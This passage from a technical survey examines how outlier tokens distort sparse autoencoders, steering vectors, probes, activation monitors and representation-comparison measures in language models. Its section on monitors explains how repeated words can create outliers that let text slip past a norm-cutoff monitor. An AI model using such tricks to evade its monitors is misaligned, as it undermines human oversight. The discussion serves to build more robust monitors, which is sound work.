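The new score doesn't help everywhere. The standard SAE identified the sentiment of product reviews more accurately (0.915 versus 0.880), which suggests that length carries useful information for that task. The improvement was only 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B, and it disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. Individual features were also no easier to interpret. A language model could describe about 20 per cent of the features in each SAE well enough to predict when they would be active.

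## Steering vectors, probes and monitors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. A probe uses a direction to measure how strongly an activation expresses a concept, and a monitor is a probe that runs on every token as the model runs. Outlier tokens can cause errors in all three. If a researcher estimates a steering vector by averaging activations over all tokens, the result may reflect the length of the prompts more than the behaviour. Excluding the outliers or using only the last token of each prompt usually prevents this. Monitors are harder to protect, because a monitor that skips some tokens can't detect anything in them.

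### Estimating a direction

Researchers usually start with positive texts, which show a behaviour or concept, and negative texts, which don't. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared several ways of turning the two sets into a direction *w*. The simplest is the difference in means:

*w* = average activation in positive texts − average activation in negative texts

A linear probe learns *w* by logistic regression. It converts the dot product of *w* and a token's activation *x* into the probability that the token comes from a positive text, with a dot product of 0 giving 50 per cent. A third method applies PCA to the activations of the positive texts and takes the first principal component. Wu and colleagues' formulas for these methods cover every token of a text.

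After scaling *w* to length one, a researcher can use it to read activations or to change them:

score of a token = *w* · *x*

steered activation = *x* + α*w*

The number α sets the strength of the steering.

Outliers affect the three methods differently. Suppose every text has 20 tokens. The first token's activation is 3,000*u*, where *u* is a unit vector, and the other 19 activations have norms of 100 and point in unrelated directions. The first tokens then account for about 98 per cent of the variance, so PCA's first component is almost exactly *u*. This direction separates first tokens from other tokens and has nothing to do with the behaviour.

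A linear probe is less vulnerable. A BOS token has the same vector in positive and negative texts, so if there are equally many of each, the probe does best by giving it a probability of 50 per cent, which requires *w* · *u* to be 0. Because the vector is so long, even a small weight on *u* would move the prediction far from 50 per cent and raise the loss, so training keeps that weight close to 0.

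Wu and colleagues also tested linear artificial tomography (LAT), which pairs activations at random, scales each pair's difference to length one and applies PCA to the differences. The scaling limits the outlier's influence but may not remove it. In the example, 9.5 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one first token, and their differences all lie close to *u* or its opposite. LAT still returns roughly *u* unless another direction, among the ordinary tokens, accounts for more of the variance.

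The next table gives average results for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Detection is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines a language model's ratings of how well the answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
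| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Outlier tokens would produce low detection scores for PCA and LAT, but the low scores aren't evidence that outliers were the cause. Neither method compares positive with negative texts, so both would often miss the concept even without outliers.

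### How prompt length gets into a steering vector

Suppose the positive prompts each have 20 tokens, the negative prompts each have 25, and every prompt begins with the same outlier of 3,000*u*. Averaging over all tokens divides the outlier by the number of tokens, so it contributes 150*u* to the positive average and 120*u* to the negative one. The difference in means therefore contains 30*u* that comes only from the difference in prompt length.

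Suppose also that the behaviour itself shifts the average by a vector of length 5, perpendicular to *u*. The last column gives the cosine similarity between this intended direction and the steering vector.

| Treatment of the first token | Positive average | Negative average | Difference | Similarity to intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150*u* | 120*u* | 30*u* | 0.16 |
| Clip its norm to 100 | 5*u* | 4*u* | 1*u* | 0.98 |
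| Exclude it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the researcher scales the untreated vector to a length of 100, its components are about 99 along *u* and only 16 along the intended direction. Adding it to an ordinary token with a norm of 100 gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the first token is about 0.7. Many heads attend to the first token because of its direction, so this steering could disturb attention throughout the text, whatever behaviour the researcher intended.

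For prompts of *n*₁ and *n*₂ tokens, the length effect is

3,000 × (1/*n*₁ − 1/*n*₂) × *u*

It is zero for texts of equal length and small for long texts. Prompts of 200 and 250 tokens would leave only 3*u*. A difference in the number of outliers has the same kind of effect as a difference in length. In LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop is an outlier, comparing statements that contain full stops with questions that don't would add a multiple of *u* even if all the texts were equally long.

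Matching the average length of the two sets is enough only if the researcher pools all tokens before averaging. Suppose the positive prompts all have 25 tokens, while half the negative prompts have 10 and half have 40. Pooling gives 120*u* for both sets. If the researcher instead averages within each prompt and then across prompts, the positive set still gives 120*u*, but the negative set gives (300*u* + 75*u*)/2, or 187.5*u*. Subtracting the negative mean from the positive mean then leaves −67.5*u*.

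Using only the last token of each prompt avoids the problem, because each prompt then contributes one vector regardless of its length. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used this method on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each question appeared once with the answer that matches the target behaviour and once with the opposite answer, and Braun recorded the activation at the answer token. The method fails only if the last token is an outlier, as a full stop can be.

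Using only the last token discards the information at all the others, so a tone that runs through a long answer may be hard to recover. This method also gives only one vector per text, so the researcher needs enough texts, although Braun found that about 150 pairs were sufficient for most behaviours. A steering vector from that many pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs.

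The steering vector also depends on what the last token is. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some of which ended before the answer. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had average similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. This suggests that a last-token vector is one of several directions that can steer a behaviour.

### Mean-centring

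Mean-centring is a way to build a steering vector without negative texts. The researcher averages the activations of texts that show the behaviour and subtracts the average activation of general text. ojorgensen (2023) proposed this in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* because activations in models such as GPT-2 XL share a large common offset, which would otherwise make up much of the steering vector.

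In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then looked up which vocabulary items each genre's average pointed to most strongly. Without centring, all three genres gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, fantasy gave words such as "enchanted", and sports gave "victorious".

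Jorgensen and colleagues also used steering to make GPT-J perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised accuracy from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating into French. At some layers, centring didn't help.

Outlier tokens probably don't fully explain the common offset. ojorgensen measured this offset by the average cosine similarity between activations, which ignores the vectors' length, so one long vector per text can't raise the average much. But the accuracy results don't show how much of the benefit came from removing an offset at ordinary tokens and how much from removing the outliers' contribution.

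Centring is a difference in means with general text as the negative set, so the same calculation applies. It removes the outliers' contribution only if the two sets of texts have similar lengths. If the behaviour texts have 20 tokens each and the general texts have 1,000, subtracting the averages leaves 150*u* − 3*u*, or 147*u*. A researcher who averages over all tokens should therefore exclude the outliers from both averages before centring.

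### Setting the strength

Activation norms vary between models and layers, so researchers often set the strength α as a multiple of the average norm:

α = *c* × average activation norm

An outlier inflates this average, especially in short texts. The table continues the example with one token of norm 3,000 and all others of norm 100.

| Tokens per text | Average norm | Median norm |
|---|---|---|
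| 10 | 390 | 100 |
| 20 | 245 | 100 |
| 128 | 123 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 100 |

With *c* = 1, the steering vector would be nearly four times as long as an ordinary activation in the first case and about the same length as one in the last. The same *c* reported in two papers could therefore mean very different steering strengths, unless both papers use the median norm.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the average-norm rule with *c* from 0.6 to 1.2. The researchers run ready-made pairs of prompts and responses from public datasets through the model and collect activations only at the response tokens. The BOS token therefore can't inflate their average, but it is excluded because it isn't a response token, not because of a rule about outliers.

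Outliers within the responses could still affect the average. One of their two models is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Excluding the first position hardly helped in Delisle and Tan's tests of Qwen-2.5-7B, so this model family may have outliers at later positions. A plot of activation norms across the response tokens would show whether the responses contain outliers.

Wu and colleagues instead multiply a chosen factor by the largest score that *w* gives any token in the evaluation texts. A maximum is more sensitive to an outlier than an average is, because longer texts don't dilute it. If the outlier has the largest score, it alone sets the scale. Wu and colleagues tested 14 factors for each concept and chose the best on separate instructions, so a wrong scale would matter only if the best strength fell outside the tested range. Overestimating the scale is harmful because stronger steering made the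 models follow instructions less well with every method.

### Whether to steer the first token

Adding a steering vector at every position also adds it to the attention sink at the first token. A vector of length 100, perpendicular to *u*, turns an ordinary token of norm 100 by 45 degrees but the first token by only about 2 degrees. RMSNorm then removes the difference in length, so the next block receives almost the same input from the first token as it would without steering. The added vector stays in the residual stream and could have more effect after a late block cancels the massive activation, but few layers remain by then.

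Moderate steering at the first token should therefore do little. Very strong steering could do harm by changing the constant key that many heads rely on. A vector containing −3,000*u* would remove the massive activation, and removing it ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions.

Steering at the first token can work, however. In three examples with GPT-2 models, ojorgensen added a vector only at that token, multiplied by 60 to 180. In one, a vector from Shakespearean text turned a story about a goose egg into archaic verse. The large multipliers don't confirm that the first token is hard to steer, because Jorgensen and colleagues also used a multiplier of 60 in GPT-2 Small when they steered only the final token. The examples include no comparison between positions, so they can't show which is best.

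Steering every token except the first is the safer default, because it preserves the attention sink and probably loses little. Running the same prompts with and without steering at the first token is an easy way to check this.

### What predicts reliable steering

Steering often fails even when the researcher reads only the last token, so outlier tokens can't be the only cause of unreliable results. In Braun's experiments, steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of test questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

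Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. The first is how closely the differences between paired activations agree in direction with the steering vector. The second is how well the steering direction separates positive from negative activations, measured by

*d*′ = distance between the two averages / √(average of the two variances)

Behaviours with higher values of either had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

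The norms were less informative. Behaviours that were easy to steer had larger differences between paired activations, but after Braun divided each behaviour's norms by their average, the distributions all looked similar. They were roughly bell-shaped, with no sign that a few huge differences dominated the average. This is good evidence that extreme norms don't explain the failures in these experiments. It doesn't extend to steering vectors averaged over all tokens, because Braun measured answer tokens, where outliers don't usually occur.

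Braun also trained classifiers that separated the activations even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This finding is weaker than it looks because Braun fitted and tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 vectors, which had 4,096 entries each. With more dimensions than vectors, some direction almost always separates the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six models and 38 datasets, again with last-token activations. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

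SNR = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

The ratio's correlation with the strength of the steering effect was 0.76, and 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets. In artificial data with a known correct direction, the ratio also closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction. A low ratio may therefore mean that the steering vector is a poor estimate, although they point out that their correlations don't establish a cause.

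The ratio is useful only when it excludes outlier tokens. In the example with prompts of 20 and 25 tokens, the denominator would be about 20,000 with ordinary tokens alone. Including the first tokens would raise it to about 790,000, so the ratio would mostly measure the outliers.

### Robust averages for corrupted examples

A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so a robust estimate of each average might protect it from bad data. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. They built each steering vector from 800 pairs of examples, corrupted up to 40 per cent of the pairs, and measured the effect on 200 other pairs.

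They corrupted the data by replacing examples with random characters, swapping the positive and negative labels, or inserting examples of a different behaviour. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10 to 20 per cent of the data. Random text had little effect even at higher levels, while swapped labels and examples of an opposing behaviour did more damage.

Random text and swapped labels mainly shortened the steering vector and changed its direction little. This is unsurprising, because if a share ε of the labels is wrong, the expected difference in means is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. Swapping 40 per cent of the labels therefore leaves a vector one fifth as long. Increasing the steering strength can compensate for that. Examples of another behaviour are more harmful because they also change the vector's direction.

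The most successful robust method was an estimator by Jasper Lee and Paul Valiant. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the estimator uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside that part less weight the further away they are, and averages again. When the corrupted data was random text, the results were indistinguishable from those for clean data up to 30 per cent corruption. When labels were swapped, the results were nearly as good except at 40 per cent corruption. The estimator was less reliable when the inserted behaviour resembled the intended one. In one such case, it treated the correct examples as outliers and moved the steering vector towards the wrong behaviour.

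Most other robust estimators barely improved on the ordinary mean. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the activations don't fit the methods' assumptions, partly because there are more dimensions than examples. But with 8,068 training examples, corruption still had a clear effect and the Lee–Valiant estimator removed only part of it, so a shortage of data can't be the full explanation.

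These experiments concern bad examples, whose activations may have ordinary norms, rather than outlier tokens, which are much easier to find. In texts of 20 tokens, the outlier moves the mean to 150*u*, so ordinary tokens are about 180 from the mean and the outlier is 2,850 from it. An estimator that reduces the weight of distant points would probably work, but excluding tokens by norm is simpler and removes the outliers' influence completely. A researcher who also suspects bad examples should exclude the outlier tokens first and then consider a robust average.

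### Monitors that read every token

A monitor has to turn many token scores into one decision about a text. Many monitors use the maximum score, known as maximum pooling, so that a single revealing token can raise an alarm, but this means an outlier can cause a false alarm.

An outlier token can get an extreme score even on a direction unrelated to it. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64, so a token of norm 100 scores about ±1.6, but a first token of norm 3,000 scores about ±47. Suppose the highest score at any other token is 5 in a harmless text and 20 in a harmful one. The table gives the maximum score under different treatments.

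| First token | Harmless text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, scores 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Unchanged, scores −47 | 5 | 20 |
| Norm clipped to 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Excluded | 5 | 20 |

In the first case, a monitor with a threshold of 10 raises an alarm on every text. Raising the threshold to 50 stops the false alarms but makes the monitor miss the harmful text. The second case has no such problem, so whether an untreated monitor works can depend on the sign of a chance similarity.

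Averaging the scores instead brings back the length problem. A first token with a score of 47 adds 2.35 to the average of a 20-token text but only 0.05 to that of a 1,000-token text, so short texts would look more suspicious. Averaging also dilutes a single harmful token in a long text.

Wu and colleagues describe their detection score as the maximum over tokens in one part of the paper and as the average in another. A constant BOS score can't have been the maximum for many concepts, because texts with and without the concept would then have tied, and difference in means could not have averaged 0.942, where 0.5 is chance.

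Excluding outliers prevents these false alarms, but the monitor can then miss information at the excluded tokens. Skipping a BOS token at the start of a text loses no information about the text, but skipping a later full stop may lose information about the sentence before it. Users can also create outliers by repeating one word many times, as in Yona and colleagues' experiments, so a monitor with a norm cutoff could ignore part of a text written to evade it.

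Clipping the norm is often the better choice for a monitor because every token still receives a score. The developer should calculate the limit from a large sample of ordinary text, not from the monitored text. But a massive activation accounts for most of an outlier's norm, so clipping also shrinks the remaining entries and makes any information in them harder to detect. A monitor can also count the tokens that exceed the limit and send texts with unusually many of them for a separate check.

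### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools translate activations into text instead of scoring them. A natural language autoencoder, for example, uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction error is a squared distance, outliers can dominate training and evaluation, as they do for sparse autoencoders.

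A BOS token's vector contains nothing about the text that follows, so any statement about that text in a tool's description of the vector must be invented or come from another source, such as the tool's own prompt. A researcher can check for such a source by applying the tool to the BOS token of several unrelated texts. The descriptions should differ only through random sampling. If they mention the topics of the texts, information is reaching the tool by some other route, and its descriptions of ordinary tokens may not come from the activations alone.

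## Comparing representations across layers and models

Researchers compare representations to see how activations change from layer to layer, or whether two models organize the same inputs similarly. A few extreme values can affect most of the measures they use more than the rest of the data does. Outlier dimensions mainly distort cosine similarity, while outlier tokens mainly distort measures based on sums of squares. Outlier tokens largely explain the well-known finding that activations seem to collapse into very few directions in the middle layers. They may also exaggerate the well-known finding that transformer layers are almost linear.

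### What the measures respond to

Activations are anisotropic if they favour some directions over others. Papers measure anisotropy in two ways. Some take the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. Others stack the vectors into a table and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the table extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions, from strongest to weakest. The share of direction *j* in the table's sum of squares is

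*p*ⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

and anisotropy in this sense is *p*₁. Matrix entropy combines all the shares into one number:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Spectral entropy is 0 if one direction accounts for everything, and log *r* if *r* directions have equal shares. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models on the same inputs. It computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each model, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree, on a scale from 0 to 1.

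| Measure | Effect of one outlier token per text | Effect of an outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | Small | Large |
| Share of the strongest direction, matrix entropy | Large | Large, but centring removes the effect of a constant value |
| Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours | Small, apart from duplicates | Large if the dimension varies a lot |
| CKA | Large, unless all vectors have the same length | Large if the dimension varies a lot |

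### Cosine similarity and outlier dimensions

Suppose two vectors both have the value 50 in one dimension, and their remaining entries are perpendicular and have a norm of 20. Their cosine similarity is

50² / (50² + 20²) = 0.86

All of it comes from the shared dimension. Subtracting 50 from that dimension in both vectors reduces the similarity to 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in four older models with 768 dimensions each. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's contribution and average it over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The table gives results for one late layer of each model and for Word2Vec, an older method that gives every word a single fixed vector.

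| Model and layer | Average cosine similarity | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |

A dimension with the same large value at every token raises all similarities without much changing their ranking, but one that varies across tokens can change the ranking too. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore compared the similarities of the same pairs before and after removing the top dimensions. With one dimension removed, the new similarities explained only 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 of BERT, and 3 per cent in layer 12 of XLNet. In layer 12 of GPT-2, they explained 82 per cent with one dimension removed and 23 per cent with three. The published figures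 for removing three and five dimensions are identical in every layer of all four models, which suggests a copying error, so the figures for five are best ignored.

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that any two words in GPT-2's last layer are almost perfectly similar, and that in late layers a word is hardly more similar to itself in another context than to a random word. But when Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis without the top five dimensions, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and words were consistently more similar to themselves in other contexts than to random words.

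Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between words in each layer with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardizing each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, improved agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer, and the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. Earlier researchers had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning, because unstandardized similarities there hardly match human judgements. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also vary a great deal. Replacing each entry with its rank within the vector helped in all layers, though often less than standardization.

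A dimension's contribution to cosine similarity is a poor guide to its effect on a model's predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing dimensions did much more damage in BERT and RoBERTa, but they removed them from every layer, so the two results are compatible.

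Some of these outlier dimensions are extreme mainly at outlier tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that they respond strongly to full stops and the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens at other positions. First tokens can't explain the high averages in the table, because only 1.6 per cent of random pairs from 128-token texts include one.

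Euclidean distance is more vulnerable because it depends on vector length. In layers 4 to 10 of GPT-2, distances computed after removing three dimensions explained at most 20 per cent of the variance in the original distances, and only 0.2 per cent in layer 9. Outlier tokens are probably the reason. If first tokens have norms of 3,000 and other tokens have norms near 100, the few pairs that include a first token account for nearly all the variation in distance.

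Standardization also needs a mean and standard deviation calculated from ordinary tokens only, because a single value of 3,000 among 128 tokens would raise its dimension's standard deviation to about 264.

### How one token lowers matrix entropy

Matrix entropy falls sharply in the middle layers of many language models and rises again near the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. As the first section explained, one outlier token is enough to produce it. The full theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also takes the directions of the other tokens into account. Let *M* be the squared norm of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared norms of all the others. Let α be the share of *R* that lies along the first token's direction. Then

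σ₁² ≥ *M* + α*R*

The square of the top singular value is the largest sum of squared projections of the table's token vectors onto any single direction. Along the first token's direction, that token contributes *M* and the others together contribute α*R*, so the square of the top singular value is at least *M* + α*R*.

Dividing by the total, *M* + *R*, gives a lower limit *p* for the share of the strongest direction. With *c* = *M*/*R*, this limit is

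*p* = (*c* + α) / (*c* + 1)

The entropy is highest when the remaining directions share the rest equally. If the table has *r* directions, this gives

*H* ≤ −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) log(*r* − 1)

In the 128-token example from earlier sections, *M* is 9,000,000 and *R* is 1,270,000. Even if α is 0, at least 87.6 per cent of the sum of squares lies in one direction, and the entropy is at most 0.97 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) out of a possible 4.85. The full table therefore looks highly compressed even if the 127 ordinary vectors are all perpendicular to one another, which is as spread out as they can be. In that case, their entropy without the first token is 4.84 nats.

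Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then tracked six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Changes in the BOS token's norm from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy (standard deviation 0.18 across models). The correlation with changes in attention sinks one layer later was weaker, at 0.58. The −0.9 is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real models, but we can learn little from it about ordinary tokens, because the BOS row is part of the table and its growth lowers the entropy whatever the other rows do.

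They also removed the cause in LLaMA3 8B by deleting what the first feed-forward block adds to the BOS token and letting the rest of the computation continue.

| LLaMA3 8B | Normal | Without the block's output at BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the middle layers | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Share of heads with a sink at BOS | 0.85–1.0 | 0 |
| BOS norm relative to other tokens | About 100 times | Less than 2 times |

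The paper gives the entropies in bits, but its plots across models show normalized entropy, where 1 is the maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to only 1.4 equally strong directions, so even the altered model would be highly compressed. A normalized entropy of 0.5 would correspond to 16 directions in a text of 256 tokens. The normalized reading is more likely, since the paper describes the result as decompression.

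Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up massive activations in several steps. Removing one step weakened the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also clipped the massive activation at a range of limits while the model ran. Lower limits generally raised the entropy and, less predictably, weakened the sinks. In some models, sinks remained after the compression disappeared.

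The entropy valley can form without the BOS token's norm growing. In Gemma 7B, that norm is large from the start, and the valley appears because the other tokens' norms fall. Those norms rise again in the late layers, and the entropy recovers.

### A stage of computation or a property of one row

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as one stage of a computation in which early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for predicting the next token. As part of their evidence, they trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations. Accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the way through the model, where compression is strongest. On 32 tests of text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts), middle layers did 10 to 20 per cent better than early and late layers. Next-token prediction, by contrast, kept improving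 up to the last layer.

The other interpretation is that the low entropy describes only the first row of the table. The theorem supports this interpretation because it assumes nothing about whether ordinary tokens are compressed. The classifier results don't show which interpretation is right. A BOS token has the same vector in every text, so any difference between texts must come from the other tokens, and the entropy of the full table barely depends on how spread out those tokens are.

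For example, suppose the outlier accounts for 99.9 per cent of the sum of squares in a 128-token text. The entropy is 0.013 nats if the remaining 0.1 per cent is spread evenly over 127 directions, and 0.008 nats if it all lies in one direction. Both values would look like zero on a plot. The almost exact match between the theoretical limit and the measured entropy in the middle layers of Pythia-410M therefore means little, because it would occur whether or not the ordinary tokens were compressed.

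The entropy without the first row would be more informative, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report it. Delisle and Tan's results for Llama-3.1-8B provide a partial substitute. Leaving out the first position reduced the strongest direction's share of the variance, *p*₁, from 96.6 to 2.9 per cent. These shares imply an entropy of at most 0.43 nats with the first position and at least 3.5 nats (−log *p*₁) without it, out of a possible 8.3. Delisle and Tan pooled many texts and subtracted the mean, so these limits don't apply directly to a single text, but they do suggest that most of the apparent compression in this model comes from one position. In models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, a researcher would have to exclude the later outliers as well.

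Leaving out the row and preventing its growth answer different questions, because only the second changes the ordinary tokens.

| Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All rows, normal model | How concentrated is the whole table? |
| Without the outlier rows, normal model | Are ordinary tokens compressed in the model as it works? |
| All rows, massive activation removed as the model runs | Does the massive activation cause the low entropy? |
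| Without the outlier rows, massive activation removed as the model runs | How do ordinary tokens change when the model loses it? |

The LLaMA3 experiment answers the third question. It removes the sinks, so its entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 is not that of ordinary tokens in the normal model. Without sinks, tokens attend more to one another, which could make their vectors more alike and lower the entropy.

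Excluding outlier tokens doesn't guarantee a high entropy either. If every ordinary vector has the value 50 in one dimension, and the vectors' remaining entries are perpendicular to one another with a norm of 20 each, about 86 per cent of the sum of squares lies in one direction. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) reports that one direction usually dominates even in randomly initialized transformers. A researcher who wants to know how varied the ordinary tokens are should therefore subtract their mean as well.

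The middle layers do differ from the others in ways that don't depend on the first row's length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how broadly each token spreads its attention and found that this score fell from about 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 when the massive activations appeared. This is evidence that tokens mix less in the middle layers, but not that their vectors occupy fewer directions.

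Models without a large first row would be a good test. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without LayerNorm. In the medium version, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, whereas in the ordinary model it jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. If classifiers also worked best on the middle layers of the version without LayerNorm, the massive activation could not be the explanation.

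### Effective rank and intrinsic dimension

Effective rank, a measure closely related to matrix entropy, gives the opposite impression of the middle layers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The residual stream had an effective rank of about 90 per cent of its 4,096 dimensions, so it was hardly compressed. The outputs of the attention blocks had an effective rank of only about 60 per cent.

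Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that they excluded vectors whose norms were more than five standard deviations from the mean. This rule is strict enough to remove one huge token per text of ordinary length, although smaller outliers could escape it. They also subtracted the mean and used a different formula. Effective rank is the number *e* raised to the power of an entropy, but the shares in that entropy come from the singular values themselves, not their squares:

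*q*ⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Leaving out the squares makes the measure much less sensitive to outliers. In the 128-token example with perpendicular vectors, it lowers the outlier's share from 87.6 to 19 per cent and raises the effective rank from 2.6 to 82. Without the outlier, both formulas give an effective rank of 127. The contrast between a residual stream of nearly full rank and one that collapses in the middle layers therefore comes partly from the formula and partly from which tokens are excluded.

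Outliers can also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. A simple estimate counts the principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 95 per cent. One outlier can reduce that count to 1, as in the first section's 512-token example. The count can also be a poor guide to what a model uses. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), eight principal components held 95 per cent of the variance in a model with 768 dimensions, but keeping only those eight raised the perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

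Other estimates use each token's distances to its nearest neighbour, *r*₁, and its second nearest, *r*₂. In *d* dimensions, the second neighbour is usually only slightly further away than the first if *d* is large. One common formula for *n* tokens is

*d* ≈ *n* / [sum of log(*r*₂/*r*₁)]

A single outlier token has little effect on the estimate. It is about equally far from all other tokens, so its distance ratio is close to 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is close to 0. In a text of 128 tokens, this raises the estimate by less than 1 per cent. When researchers pool many texts, they have to remove duplicates first, because BOS vectors are identical in every text, which makes the distances between them zero and the ratio undefined. An outlier dimension can distort the estimate more than an outlier token. If it varies far more than the other dimensions, it largely determines which tokens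 are neighbours and pushes the estimate towards 1.

### Whether transformer layers are nearly linear

A layer is linear if multiplying its input by one fixed matrix gives its output. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, found scores of about 0.99 out of 1 for consecutive layers of models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT. They centred the activations of two neighbouring layers and divided each table by the square root of its sum of squares, which gives *X* and *Y*. They then looked for the matrix *A* that best predicts *Y* from *X*:

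linearity score = 1 − smallest possible value of ‖*XA* − *Y*‖²

Adjacent layers can be compared by the fraction of the next layer's sum of squares that a linear map can predict. An outlier token can dominate this score, as it can dominate the fraction of variance explained for a sparse autoencoder. Outlier tokens are also easy to predict in the middle layers. Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B that the first token's vector hardly changes from layer to layer once the massive activation has appeared. If outliers hold 99 per cent of the sum of squares and a linear map predicts them perfectly, the score is at least 0.99, even if the map predicts nothing about ordinary tokens.

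Razzhigaev and colleagues don't describe any treatment of outlier tokens. They chose the score partly because it is robust to differences in scale between layers, and *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), a tool for studying models that process both images and text, uses it for the same reason. But, as with sparse autoencoders, dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the outlier's share of the total.

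Outliers probably don't fully explain the high linearity scores between adjacent layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer adds little to the residual stream compared with what is already there. Each layer's vectors are therefore mostly copies of the previous layer's, which a linear map predicts easily. When they subtracted the previous layer's vectors and scored only what each layer adds, linearity fell considerably. The scores with the residual stream included also declined during training, whereas growing outliers alone would have raised them.

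Some evidence for linearity doesn't depend on the score. Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the most linear layers, or replaced them with linear maps, and the models' performance hardly suffered. *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map, which raised perplexity by only 1.71. However, linear maps explained 17 per cent of the variance in that model's first block, 58 per cent in block 15 and 93 per cent in the last. In GPT-2 they explained about 95 per cent throughout. Models often cancel their massive activations in the last blocks, so the 93 per cent may partly reflect outlier tokens, where the output is easy to predict.

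Calculating the score for ordinary tokens alone would show how much outliers contribute. Identifying the tokens with the largest errors would also help, since Razzhigaev and colleagues found that a few tokens in OPT-1.3B had far larger errors than the rest.

### CKA between models

CKA gives extra weight to the directions with the most variance. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, write it as a sum over pairs of principal components, one from each model:

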